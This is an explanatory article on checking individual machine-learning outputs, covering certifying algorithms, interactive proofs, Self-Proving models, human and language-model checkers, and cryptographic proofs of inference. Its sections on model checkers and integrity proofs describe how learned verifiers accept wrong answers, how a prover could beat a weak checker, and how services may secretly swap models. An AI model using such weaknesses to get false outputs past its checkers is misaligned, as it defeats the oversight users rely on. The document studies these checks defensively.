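# Proofs of correctness for individual machine-learning outputs in medicine, finance and critical infrastructure

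## Average accuracy and the single case

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It takes an input, such as a chest scan, a loan application or the current state of a power grid, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or a setting for the generators. Developers usually justify trust in a model by its accuracy, the share of test cases it answers correctly. But even when average accuracy is high, a single wrong answer in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure can injure a patient, deny someone credit or black out a city. A proof of correctness for an individual output comes with one answer and concerns only that answer, and a small program can check it without relying on the model.

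### What a test score measures

Suppose a hospital network uses a model that is right 99.9% of the time to make a million decisions. It should expect about 1,000 errors, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which outputs are wrong. The wrong outputs look like the right ones, so a clinician would have to redo all million decisions to find them. Nor does the figure establish whether the output for a particular patient is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, noting that average accuracy over many inputs guarantees nothing about any particular input. Confidence scores don't solve the problem, since a well-calibrated score of 99% means only that about 99 in 100 outputs with that score are right. Coverage guarantees, which are statistical guarantees about sets of predictions, also hold only as rates over many cases.

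The average can also hide differences in accuracy between groups of patients. Suppose 1% of the million patients have an unusual anatomy, and the model errs on one in ten of them and on nobody else. Overall accuracy is still 99.9%, but all 1,000 errors are now among 10,000 people, for whom the model is only 90% accurate.

A well-documented hardware example is Intel's Pentium processor, which was found in 1994 to make occasional division errors because five entries were missing from a lookup table on the chip. Intel estimated that an average user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) put the rate at one in nine billion divisions for random double-precision numbers. But when Pratt divided small whole numbers after subtracting one millionth from them, an error of at least one part in a million occurred about once every 400 divisions. A device's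 failure rate depends on its mix of inputs, so a user whose inputs differ from the tester's has a different rate, which is usually unknown. Intel eventually agreed to replace the processor for anyone who asked, and put the cost of the bug at $475 million.

### How far testing can reach

More testing helps, but the number of trials limits how low a failure rate it can establish. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. When all n trials succeed, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. At that value, pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Under the rule, a surgeon who has done 300 operations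 of one type without a given complication still cannot rule out a complication rate of 1%.

The rule is easy to satisfy for modest targets but practically impossible for extreme ones. The last column below is based on a hypothetical service that handles 1,000 cases a day and never fails.

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
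| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 8,200 years |

These counts assume that no trial fails. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The trials also have to be independent, because a thousand near-copies of one scan provide little more evidence than one scan, and they have to reflect the conditions in which people will use the system. If the developer retrains the model, the results apply only to the old version.

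Aviation engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli took the usual requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. At the strict end, with a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. A tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once. They also tried fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 bugs had to be removed before the software was good enough, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

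Butler and Finelli's paper describes an exception that bears on medicine and finance. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so each input gets a tiny share of the permitted risk. A system that receives one input a day, and that a tester can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement. Many clinical and lending decisions are slow in this sense. But Butler and Finelli noted that someone must also establish whether each test answer was right, which often takes far longer than running the program. Faster computers hardly help when the right answer depends on a biopsy result or on whether a borrower repaid over five years.

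Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on two decades of this debate and reached much the same view. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but there was now doubt about the simulation and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. That seems right, and it matters for the case for proofs, because 3,000 representative trials may be enough where an error rate of one in a thousand is tolerable.

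*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems by their failure rates. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of input conditions, and a statistical procedure estimates from samples whether the model stays within the limit. The paper's example is an automatic braking system held to aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. The work is a proof of concept and does not include a full empirical test. The procedure relies in part on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. Under this inequality, holding that error to one billionth with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. Even then, the certificate would give only a failure rate over the stated conditions and would not establish whether the system has correctly detected the pedestrian now in front of the car.

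### Checking each answer

Another way to deal with a rare error is to check every result. The faulty Pentium's best-known wrong division is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. Multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835 again, apart from rounding, but on the faulty chip the result was 256 short. A user who checked each division this way would have caught the error immediately, without knowing about the lookup table or estimating how often it failed.

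Few tasks are as easy to reverse as division, and for the rest the answer needs some company. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, use the greatest common divisor as a teaching example, and it is small enough to show all the parts. The *input* is a pair of numbers, say 1,071 and 462. The *output* is the number offered as the answer, here 21. The *specification* is a formal statement of what makes an output acceptable for a given input: it must divide both numbers, and no larger number may do so. Whatever produces the output is the *prover*. Along with 21 it supplies a *certificate*, which is extra data that make the answer easy to check. In this case the certificate is the pair −3 and 7, because

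−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

The *checker* is a short, trusted program that receives the input, output and certificate, and accepts or rejects. Here it confirms that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. These checks prove that 21 is the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. Now suppose a buggy prover returns 7, which also divides both numbers. The checker would accept no certificate for 7, because the left side is a multiple of 21 whatever whole numbers replace −3 and 7, and so cannot equal 7.

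The user has to trust the specification, the input data, the checker and the hardware that runs the checker, which together form the *trusted base*. The prover is outside it, so the user does not need to trust the prover or know how it found −3 and 7.

### From program checking to certifying algorithms

Checks of this kind are old. McConnell and colleagues trace a partial test for multiplication to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. Since the 1950s, users of linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources, have been able to confirm that a solution is the best possible by comparing it with the solution of a paired problem. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of how to check a program's answer on one input without examining the program's code.

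In Blum and Kannan's scheme, the checker asks the same program further questions and looks for inconsistencies, so the user does not have to trust the program. Suppose the program says that two networks, G and H, are different, meaning that no relabelling of one's points gives the other. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, scrambles the labels of the chosen network, and runs the program on G and the scrambled copy. If the networks do differ, a correct program's answers match the coin every time. If they are really the same, the scrambled copy gives no information about the toss, and the program has only a one-in-two chance of matching it. After twenty tosses, the chance that a wrong answer survives is below one in a million. However, a program that is right on this input but wrong on others may still fail the check. McConnell and colleagues also object that Blum and Kannan put no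 limit on how complicated the checker may be, as long as it runs reasonably fast, and simply assume that it is correct.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way to run code from an untrusted supplier by making the supplier prove that the code is safe. The owner of the computer, the "code consumer", publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier, or "code producer", writes the program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Before running the program, the consumer's machine works out from the code itself which statement needs proving, then checks that the attached proof establishes it. If someone tampers with the code, it either fails the check or still obeys the policy. The consumer therefore needs to trust only the policy and a simple proof checker, not the supplier, the supplier's tools or the channel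 by which the code arrived. Finding the proof may be slow and may need human help, but the supplier does this work, and only once per program.

However, Necula's proofs cover the safety of the program as a whole. In his main worked example, a routine that adds up a list of numbers, the policy requires the result to be an integer, but a routine that returned the wrong integer would still pass.

Certifying algorithms give evidence that each individual answer is correct. They grew out of a mistake in LEDA, a widely used software library. In 1991 its developers added a program that decides whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program's method had a sound mathematical proof, but in 1993 a researcher sent two of the developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a network that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing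 of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the programming mistake, and they concluded that the program should return more than a yes or no. The revised program returned a certificate with each answer: a planar layout for a yes, and for a no, a part of the network that belongs to one of two families that cannot be drawn without crossings. The first certifying version was slower than the original program, and the developers needed some time to produce one that was equally fast.

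In this scheme the prover supplies the certificate and a separate checker tests it, so the user no longer has to trust either the program or the theory behind it. The user needs to understand why a network that contains such a piece cannot be planar, but not why every non-planar network contains one. The checkers are also small. In LEDA, the program that finds the largest possible set of pairings in a network has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Acceptance establishes only that this output is right for this input, so the next input needs its own check. The approach is still in use. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies it to tools that verify software, so that users can check a tool's verdict on a program using a certificate.

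Good certificates are not always available. At the time of the survey, the known certifying methods for some problems were slower than the ordinary ones. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying with little increase in running time, but their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct on every permitted input, and they admit that it is not practical. The construction cannot work even in principle for a model with known errors, since no such proof can exist for a model that is wrong on, say, one input in a thousand. The model's correct outputs can still have certificates if the task has a specification and someone has found a form of evidence that fits it.

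### What is left to trust

A sound checker can still test the wrong thing. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a sorting checker that confirms only that a list is in order, and so accepts a list that is missing an entry. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The checker needs its own copy of the original input, or some way to detect changes to it, because a faulty prover could otherwise alter the input to match its output. Neither precaution helps if the input was already wrong when it arrived. If a laboratory attaches a blood result to the wrong patient's record, a checker can correctly accept a dose that is right for the recorded result but wrong for the patient.

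Faults in the checker are easier to deal with because the checker is short. Programmers can write it in a language chosen for ease of formal verification, even a slow one, and prove once that it is correct for every output it will check. Hardware faults are harder to rule out. Multiplying back exposed the Pentium's division error because the defect was in the table used for division, and multiplication still worked correctly.

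## Proofs that accompany one output

A prover can certify a greatest common divisor by sending the checker two numbers in a single message. For many other problems nobody knows a short certificate, but a checker can still verify the answer through an interactive proof, in which it asks questions that the prover cannot predict. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to machine learning in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, the published version of their 2024 paper. They define a Self-Proving model as one that gives an answer and then proves to a fixed checker that the answer is correct.

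### How the exchange works

For one input, the exchange has four steps:

1. The prover receives the input and commits to an output.
2. The checker, which has both the input and the output, sends the prover a query. It may choose the query at random.
3. The prover replies. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and each query may depend on earlier replies.
4. The checker accepts or rejects the output.

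The checker (the "verifier" in the theory of interactive proofs) has to be fast and do less work than the prover, since otherwise it could compute the answer itself. It also needs two properties. *Completeness* means that some honest prover gets the correct output accepted on every input. *Soundness* means that the checker accepts a wrong output with probability at most s, the *soundness error*. This limit holds for every input and every prover, including one that knows the checker's code and has unlimited computing power. A developer can therefore retrain or replace the model without a new proof of soundness.

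The coin-toss test for different networks shows how queries help. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised it as an interactive proof, and Blum and Kannan adapted it for checking programs. The prover has to say which network the checker scrambled. If the networks are the same, the prover can only guess, so the soundness error after k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ. The prover must not know the tosses in advance, or it could pass every round. Gozon and Tian (2026) point out in *Self-Proving LLMs* that a checker without randomness gains nothing from asking questions, because the prover could work out the whole conversation beforehand and send it as one message.

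Random queries can also settle claims that would take far too long to check directly. Suppose the output is the sum of a polynomial's values over all 2⁴⁰⁰ ways of setting 400 variables to 0 or 1. In the "sum-check" protocol, the prover first sends a polynomial in the first variable, which should equal the sum over all settings of the other variables. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then sets the first variable to a random number and asks for the same kind of polynomial in the second variable. After 400 rounds, every variable has a number, and the checker evaluates the original polynomial once at those numbers to check the final value.

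A prover who claims a wrong total has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round, because the right one would not add up to that total. Two different polynomials of degree five agree at no more than five points, so they almost certainly differ at a random point, which leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this protocol with random numbers from a range of 2⁶¹ − 1 values. Over 400 rounds, the soundness error is at most 2,000 in 2⁶¹ − 1, which is below 2⁻⁵⁰.

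In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. That covers a huge range of problems, but only ones stated formally. Gozon and Tian note that many questions people ask language models are too ambiguous to state that way. They also call the proofs behind Shamir's theorem highly unnatural, because these consist of polynomial coefficients, which look nothing like the text that language models learn from.

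### The divisor proof in full

The greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 needs only one message and has a soundness error of zero. The prover can find the certificate with Euclid's procedure, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

1,071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder above zero, 21, is the answer. Working backwards, 21 = 462 − 3 × 147, and 147 = 1,071 − 2 × 462, so

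21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071.

The checker does two divisions to confirm that 21 divides both numbers, then two multiplications and one subtraction to confirm that 3,234 − 3,213 = 21. It doesn't repeat any of the steps above.

Both divisions are necessary. Without the division of 1,071, for example, the checker would accept 42, because 42 divides 462 and equals 14 × 462 − 6 × 1,071. The checker always does two divisions, whereas Euclid's procedure takes only three for this pair but can take as many as 18 for numbers below 10,000.

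### What an accepted proof is worth

A trained model will not match the honest prover on every input. Amit and colleagues therefore define *verifiability*, written β, as the probability that the checker accepts the model's output when the input is drawn from a stated distribution. Verifiability is an average over inputs for a particular model, whereas soundness is a property of the checker and holds for every input. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the developer's tests may therefore see a different β. If the model does badly on the new patients, more of its outputs will fail the check, but each wrong output still has at most probability s of passing.

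Two useful results follow. Let c be the probability that the model's output is correct. Accepted outputs are either correct or wrong, so

β = Pr[accepted and correct] + Pr[accepted and wrong].

The first term is at most c, and soundness keeps the second at or below s. Hence β ≤ c + s, or

c ≥ β − s.

The same split limits the errors among accepted outputs. Outputs that are both accepted and wrong make up at most s of all cases, and accepted outputs make up β, so

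Pr[wrong, given accepted] ≤ s/β.

The table applies both results to a model that proves 90% of its outputs.

| Soundness error s | Probability that the model is correct, at least β − s | Errors among accepted outputs, at most s/β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 1 in 90 |
| 2⁻²³ (about 1 in 8.4 million) | just under 90% | about 1 in 7.5 million |

The s/β limit is simple but loose. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.01, at most about 10% of outputs can be wrong, and the checker accepts at most 1% of those. The error rate among accepted outputs is then at most about 0.11%, a tenth of the figure in the table.

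Both results are still averages over inputs. For a single input, soundness limits the chance that the checker accepts a wrong output, which is different from the chance that an accepted output is wrong. Suppose a model always misdiagnoses one rare disease. The checker will reject almost all of those diagnoses, but any it accepts will be wrong. This problem disappears when s is zero and hardly matters when s is 2⁻²³, but an s of 0.01 is a weak guarantee for an individual patient.

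Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose output fails the check should ask the model again or find a better model. Each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, which is riskier when s is large. If the model keeps giving wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes within 100 attempts can be as high as 63% when s is 0.01, compared with about 1 in 84,000 when s is 2⁻²³.

### Training a model to prove its answers

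Completeness means only that a successful prover exists. A model that has learned to give correct answers has not necessarily learned to prove them. Amit and colleagues propose two methods for training models to do so.

*Transcript Learning* trains a model on transcripts of exchanges that ended in acceptance. Each transcript contains the input, the output, the checker's queries and the prover's replies. The model learns to reproduce the output and replies one token (a short unit of text, such as a word or digit) at a time. Amit and colleagues prove that each training step, on average, moves the model in the direction that most increases its chance of reproducing an accepted transcript exactly. The checker accepts any exact reproduction, so this chance is a lower limit on verifiability. They also prove that the method can reach any verifiability target below 100% if the model family is capable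 of it, under mathematical assumptions that deep networks generally do not satisfy. The number of examples in that result grows with the square of the proof's length, which is a reason to design short proofs.

If a fast algorithm can act as the honest prover, the developer can run it to produce the transcripts. Otherwise the developer can sometimes start with the solution and build a problem to match. For example, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is hard, but it is easy to choose the factors, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. A model trained on problems built this way may learn patterns in how the developer built them and then fail on problems from elsewhere.

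*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* needs no transcripts. The model gives an output and replies to queries from a simulated checker. If the checker accepts, the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write everything it wrote in that exchange. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. This training increases verifiability directly, but the model can't improve unless it sometimes produces an acceptable proof. Amit and colleagues therefore start with a model that has already had some Transcript Learning.

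They describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way of training language models, as an implementation of this second method. A checker scores the model's answers during training, but a user gets a per-instance proof only if a sound checker also examines each output once the model is in use.

### The divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on the greatest common divisor. They used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters; transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. The inputs were pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000, drawn so that small numbers appeared more often than in a uniform sample. They then tested each model on 1,000 new pairs.

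| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to write proofs lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. The proofs were much harder to learn than the answers. After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave the correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. A user would have had to treat those answers like wrong ones.

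Reinforcement learning helped but was slow, taking four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. The gain was larger than it appears in the table, because this run started from a weaker model than the one in the second row. The paper puts the starting verifiability at 40% in one place and 48% in another.

Annotations, which add some of the working to training examples, made the biggest difference. For 1,071 and 462, an annotation would list the first few quotients and remainders from Euclid's procedure before the final pair, −3 and 7. The model learns to write out this working too, and a simple program removes it before the proof reaches the checker, so the checker's task and soundness stay the same. With annotations, verifiability after the same 100,000 iterations was 96.0% instead of 60.3%, and a run took about 75 minutes.

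Every trained model scored higher than it could have by only copying out the steps of Euclid's procedure. A model that only copied the steps would fail on pairs that need more steps than the annotations in its training data included, and Amit and colleagues calculated the highest score such a model could reach for each annotation length. In a test of 68 bases for writing the numbers, models also did a few points better when the base had more distinct prime factors.

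The experiment shows that a network can learn to write certificates that a sound checker accepts. It provides little evidence about harder tasks, because Euclid's procedure already solves this task perfectly and also produces the certificate. With current methods, each new task also needs its own trained model and a checker that someone has written and proved sound.

### Language-model agents as provers

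General-purpose language models can now write some of these proofs without special training. Shu and colleagues built MERLIN-BENCH, a set of 100 cases in which an agent (a language model that can also write and run programs) must convince a checker that a claim is true. The agent has ten minutes and one attempt. In 36 cases it submits a single certificate. In another 40 it must pass several rounds of queries, and the soundness error, which is the chance that the checker accepts a false claim, is below 2⁻²³. The other 24 use existing tools such as Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

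In the main comparison of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, passing 24 of the 40 interactive cases and 62 of the 100 cases overall. Its interactive score averaged 21 over three runs. Anthropic's Claude 5 Opus passed 18 interactive cases and Kimi K3 passed three. These scores measure a kind of verifiability, but on deliberately difficult inputs, because Shu and colleagues kept a case only if at least one weaker model had failed it. Models stronger than those tested were available by the end of 2026.

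Many failures came from mishandling the exchange. GPT-5.6 Sol made practical errors, such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the protocol, in 17.5% of its interactive runs, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 45%. Advice about procedure, such as saving the checker's messages and leaving time to submit, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14 out of 40. An expert's explanation of how each problem was constructed, with a strategy for solving it, raised them to 22. Tools had an even larger effect. Sol passed 12 of 18 single-certificate cases with its usual tools and only two of them without.

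Such failures reduce verifiability but not soundness, because they leave the user without a proof but don't mislead the user with a false one. The benchmark doesn't test soundness in practice, because every claim in it is true. Shu and colleagues propose a future version with two sessions for each question, one to prove the claim and one to prove its opposite. An agent would score only if exactly one session succeeded. The accepted session would also reveal the answer, even if the test's designers didn't know it.

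### When a person does the checking

So far the checker has been a program that carries out every test correctly. People make mistakes, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what this does to the guarantee. Suppose a test, done correctly, lets a false claim pass with probability at most q. Suppose also that the person does the test correctly with probability at least c, whatever the model has replied. A false claim then fails with probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes with probability at most

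1 − c(1 − q).

For the divisor check, q is zero, so if a person does the arithmetic correctly 99% of the time, the soundness error rises from zero to as much as 1%.

More tests can bring the error back down. In the protocol Zhang and colleagues propose, the person rejects the claim as soon as one test fails, and accepts it once the product of the limits for the tests passed so far falls to a chosen target. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim never exceeds this target, even if the model adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far. However, every extra test is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

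Their main example is an organiser who checks a conference schedule for clashes by testing randomly chosen requirements against the records. Suppose there are 100 requirements, the schedule breaks one of them, and the organiser does each test correctly 95% of the time. One test lets the bad schedule pass with probability up to 1 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.9905, so the organiser needs 314 tests to bring the limit below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would give about the same limit. Over 314 tests, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule falls almost to zero.

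Random tests work better when each one is likely to catch an error. To check that two matrices A and B multiply to give C, a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes far less work than the full multiplication, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one full multiplication for the same total effort. In their model, the person does the full multiplication correctly with probability 0.938, so the error limit is 6.2%, above their 5% target. If the person gets each small test right at least 98.9% of the time, the five tests would have an error limit of about 3% and meet both that target and the one for accepting true claims.

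The organiser can also investigate suspicious entries without losing the guarantee, as long as each round still includes a random test with a probability fixed in advance. Each pass then provides less evidence, so the review takes longer.

These results depend on knowing c, but Zhang and colleagues assumed its value in their examples, and no people took part in the study. Measuring c would be difficult because it has to hold even for replies designed to confuse the person. Earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite give some reason for doubt. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and the judges' combined verdict was unreliable.

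### When the checker is also a model

If the checker is a language model, its soundness error usually has no proved limit. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested such a checker on multiple-choice science questions. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered each question and defended its answer with a few short claims, which the checker, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged. The checker accepted an unrevised answer for 77% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test, and 84.2% of those answers were correct.

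Answers to the other questions were correct about 30 percentage points less often, so the checker's verdict was useful. But nearly one in six accepted answers was wrong. These figures also imply that the checker accepted about half of all wrong answers, even though nobody had told the prover to defend wrong answers. When two GPT-5.4 models were paired, 97.6% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 43%. On a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that some weaker pairings accepted were no more accurate than those they rejected, and sometimes less accurate.

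Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that a learned prover and checker form a valid interactive proof only if training reduces the checker's worst-case error. Training usually reduces the average error instead, and a checker with a low average error may still be wrong every time on certain inputs.

Hammond and Adam-Day also trained GPT-4o as prover and GPT-4o-mini as checker to decide whether Python programs, some containing a subtle bug, met their written descriptions. The best arrangements improved accuracy by about 11% over a checker trained alone, and most also reduced the share of programs that the checker judged wrongly in all ten attempts. But they warn against treating these methods, in their current form, as a guarantee of safety.

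Other researchers are looking for guarantees stronger than average accuracy but weaker than full soundness. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies learned checkers that reject every false chain of reasoning, but only for most problems from a given distribution. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a checker that learns as it works through a series of problems, with a limit on how often it may accept faulty reasoning. The first guarantee may not cover a patient with an unusual case, and the second allows some mistakes without identifying which answers they affect.

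## Guarantees that are often confused with correctness

Suppose a model labels a patient's chest scan "no tumour". A proof that the label is correct would have to establish that the patient has no tumour. A vendor can instead guarantee that a particular model produced the label, that small changes to the image would not alter it, that sets of labels from the same procedure usually contain the correct one, or that the model is accurate on average. All of these guarantees can hold even if the patient has a tumour, though some are also called "proofs" or "certificates".

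### Proof that a stated model ran

An *integrity proof* establishes that a stated model produced the output from a stated input. Researchers also call this verifiable inference. The vendor first publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. A commitment is a short fingerprint that the vendor cannot later match to different weights. For each scan x, the vendor returns a label y with a proof that

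y = F(W, x),

where W stands for the committed weights and F for the calculation that turns weights and a scan into a label. The hospital can check the proof without having the weights.

Proofs of inference are useful because a hospital that sends scans to a remote service cannot see whether the service runs the approved model or a cheaper one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proofs could show that the system in use is the certified one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the same problem for chatbots, where a routing service may secretly swap in another model to save money.

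But the equation contains nothing about the patient's actual condition. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verifiable computation, stress that this kind of proof takes the computation as given and does not check it against a specification. If the committed model misses a tumour, the equation F(W, x) = "no tumour" is still true. Completeness requires that an honest vendor can get a proof of a true equation accepted, so the vendor can prove the model's wrong outputs as easily as its right ones.

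### From arithmetic to a short proof

A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear functions in between. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how a prover turns these steps into constraints. Take a single neuron that receives the pixel values 2 and 3, multiplies them by the weights 4 and −1, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The constraints are

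a = 4 × 2, b = −1 × 3, c = a + b,

together with a requirement that the pair (c, output) appears in a table of permitted pairs. The prover has to supply a = 8, b = −3, c = 5 and an output of 5. Any other output breaks at least one constraint.

A real network has too many of these values for the checker to inspect. Instead, the prover commits to all of them, and the checker uses random queries to test the constraints together. Each entry of a matrix product is a large sum, so the sum-check protocol can handle the multiplications. A lookup argument confirms that every non-linear step matches the table. To avoid a live exchange, the prover derives the queries by applying a cryptographic hash function to everything it has sent so far. The proof then fits in one message that anyone can check later.

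Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number. Modulo 13, for example, 15 and 2 are the same number, so a prover could replace a true total of 15 with 2 unless further constraints limit the range of each value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by using a prime of about 2.1 billion and proving a bound for every step. In one test, the checker rejected a false calculation but accepted it once Solberg removed a single range check, so the constraints are part of the trusted base.

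Ordinary models also use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Solberg replaces the model with an integer version that fixes every rounding step, and the proof covers only that version. For the language model Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A developer who converted a scan classifier this way would have to measure its accuracy again.

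### What integrity proofs cost

The computation these proofs require has fallen quickly. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The table shows four later systems. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) presents one that runs on a laptop, and *ZKTorch* (2025) presents one for powerful conventional processors. The figures for FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, come from Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

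| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jolt Atlas* | nanoGPT, 0.25 million parameters | Laptop | 14 s | 0.5 s |
| *ZKTorch* | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Conventional processors | 599 s | 12 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One graphics processor | 92.5 s | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | One graphics processor | About 9 s on average | 17 s |

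These times are not directly comparable because the hardware and the amount of text differ. FlashProve's nine seconds is also an average per request. According to Solberg, it reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together, so a whole batch takes nearly four minutes. By default, each of its proofs checks only the single most likely next token, whereas a Sable proof covers every token of a reply.

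In Solberg's tests, making a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For FlashProve, it takes 70 to 95 times the normal computing time. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for FlashProve's test model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Most image classifiers are much smaller than these language models, so time and money alone would probably not stop a hospital from asking for integrity proofs.

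Proof sizes vary more than the times. A zkLLM proof is less than 200 kilobytes, a FlashProve proof about 19 megabytes and a Sable proof about 135 megabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the network into parts and gives each part a proof of under four kilobytes, whatever the part's dimensions. The proofs also differ in secrecy. FlashProve's are *zero-knowledge*, which means they reveal nothing about the weights. Sable's are not, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

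### What the cryptography adds to the trusted base

Integrity proofs usually provide a weaker guarantee than the divisor and sum-check proofs, because a prover with enough computing power could find different data that match the same commitment, or keep changing its messages until the hash function returned queries that a false proof would pass. Their soundness therefore depends on the assumption that no real prover can do either.

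Solberg models the hash function's outputs as truly random and calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for each round of the proof. By the usual estimate, a cheat who computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would have at most about a 2⁻⁴³ chance of success, or one in nine trillion. Older systems such as zkLLM rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Xia and colleagues consider hash-based systems plausibly safe against such a computer.

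The software needs trust too. Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the calculation. The server commits to the value of every neuron. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking isolated neurons worked poorly because the differences between two models' calculations usually appeared only in the late layers.

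In the experiments, the path test never missed a model that behaved very differently from the promised one, and several attempts to forge a calculation failed. But the formal guarantee applies only when the server substitutes a substantially different model. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for audits where repeated queries raise the chance of detection or the server would face a penalty if caught. Neither repeated queries nor penalties help much if the server alters the result of a single scan.

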